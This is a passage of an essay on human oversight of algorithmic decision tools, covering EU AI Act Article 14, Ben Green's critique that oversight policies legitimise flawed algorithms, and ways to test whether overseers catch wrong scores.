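Article 14 gives people a way to override a tool, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. The requirement to make people aware of automation bias is also modest, since even practice does not reliably make them check more. The duty to give staff real authority may matter more, because a right to override has little value if staff risk discipline for using it.

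### Can oversight rules protect flawed tools?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 policies that call for some form of human oversight and argues that such policies can do harm. He claims that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, because they struggle to judge an algorithm's quality and to tell which of its recommendations are wrong. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed tools. An agency can answer criticism of an inaccurate algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on an employee who had little chance of preventing it, instead of on the people who chose or built the algorithm.

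Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

The Allegheny study partly answers the first claim, since staff there corrected many wrong scores. But they had the original records, experience without the tool and permission to disagree. A rule that merely requires a human decision guarantees none of these. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that effective oversight requires an overseer with the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to act on it and suitable intentions. A tired buyer with 24 seconds per order lacks at least one of these, and a manager with a bonus at stake may lack another.

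Defenders of the AI Act can also reply that, in addition to human oversight, it separately requires high-risk systems to meet standards for risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness, so the presence of a human does not excuse a poor tool. This answers part of Green's second claim. It is less reassuring after conditions change, because a system that once met the accuracy standard may no longer meet it, and the people overseeing it may be the first able to notice.

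Green argues most convincingly against treating oversight as a substitute for a good tool. His argument is not a reason to take away the shop manager's right to change an order after the competitor has closed. His demand for evidence is practical, because an organisation can test its overseers before relying on them. It could give staff old cases in which some scores are deliberately wrong, then count how many of those they correct and how many accurate ones they reject. To learn how staff handle changed conditions, the organisation would have to include cases in which the inputs look normal and the only sign of trouble is a note from someone who has seen what changed.
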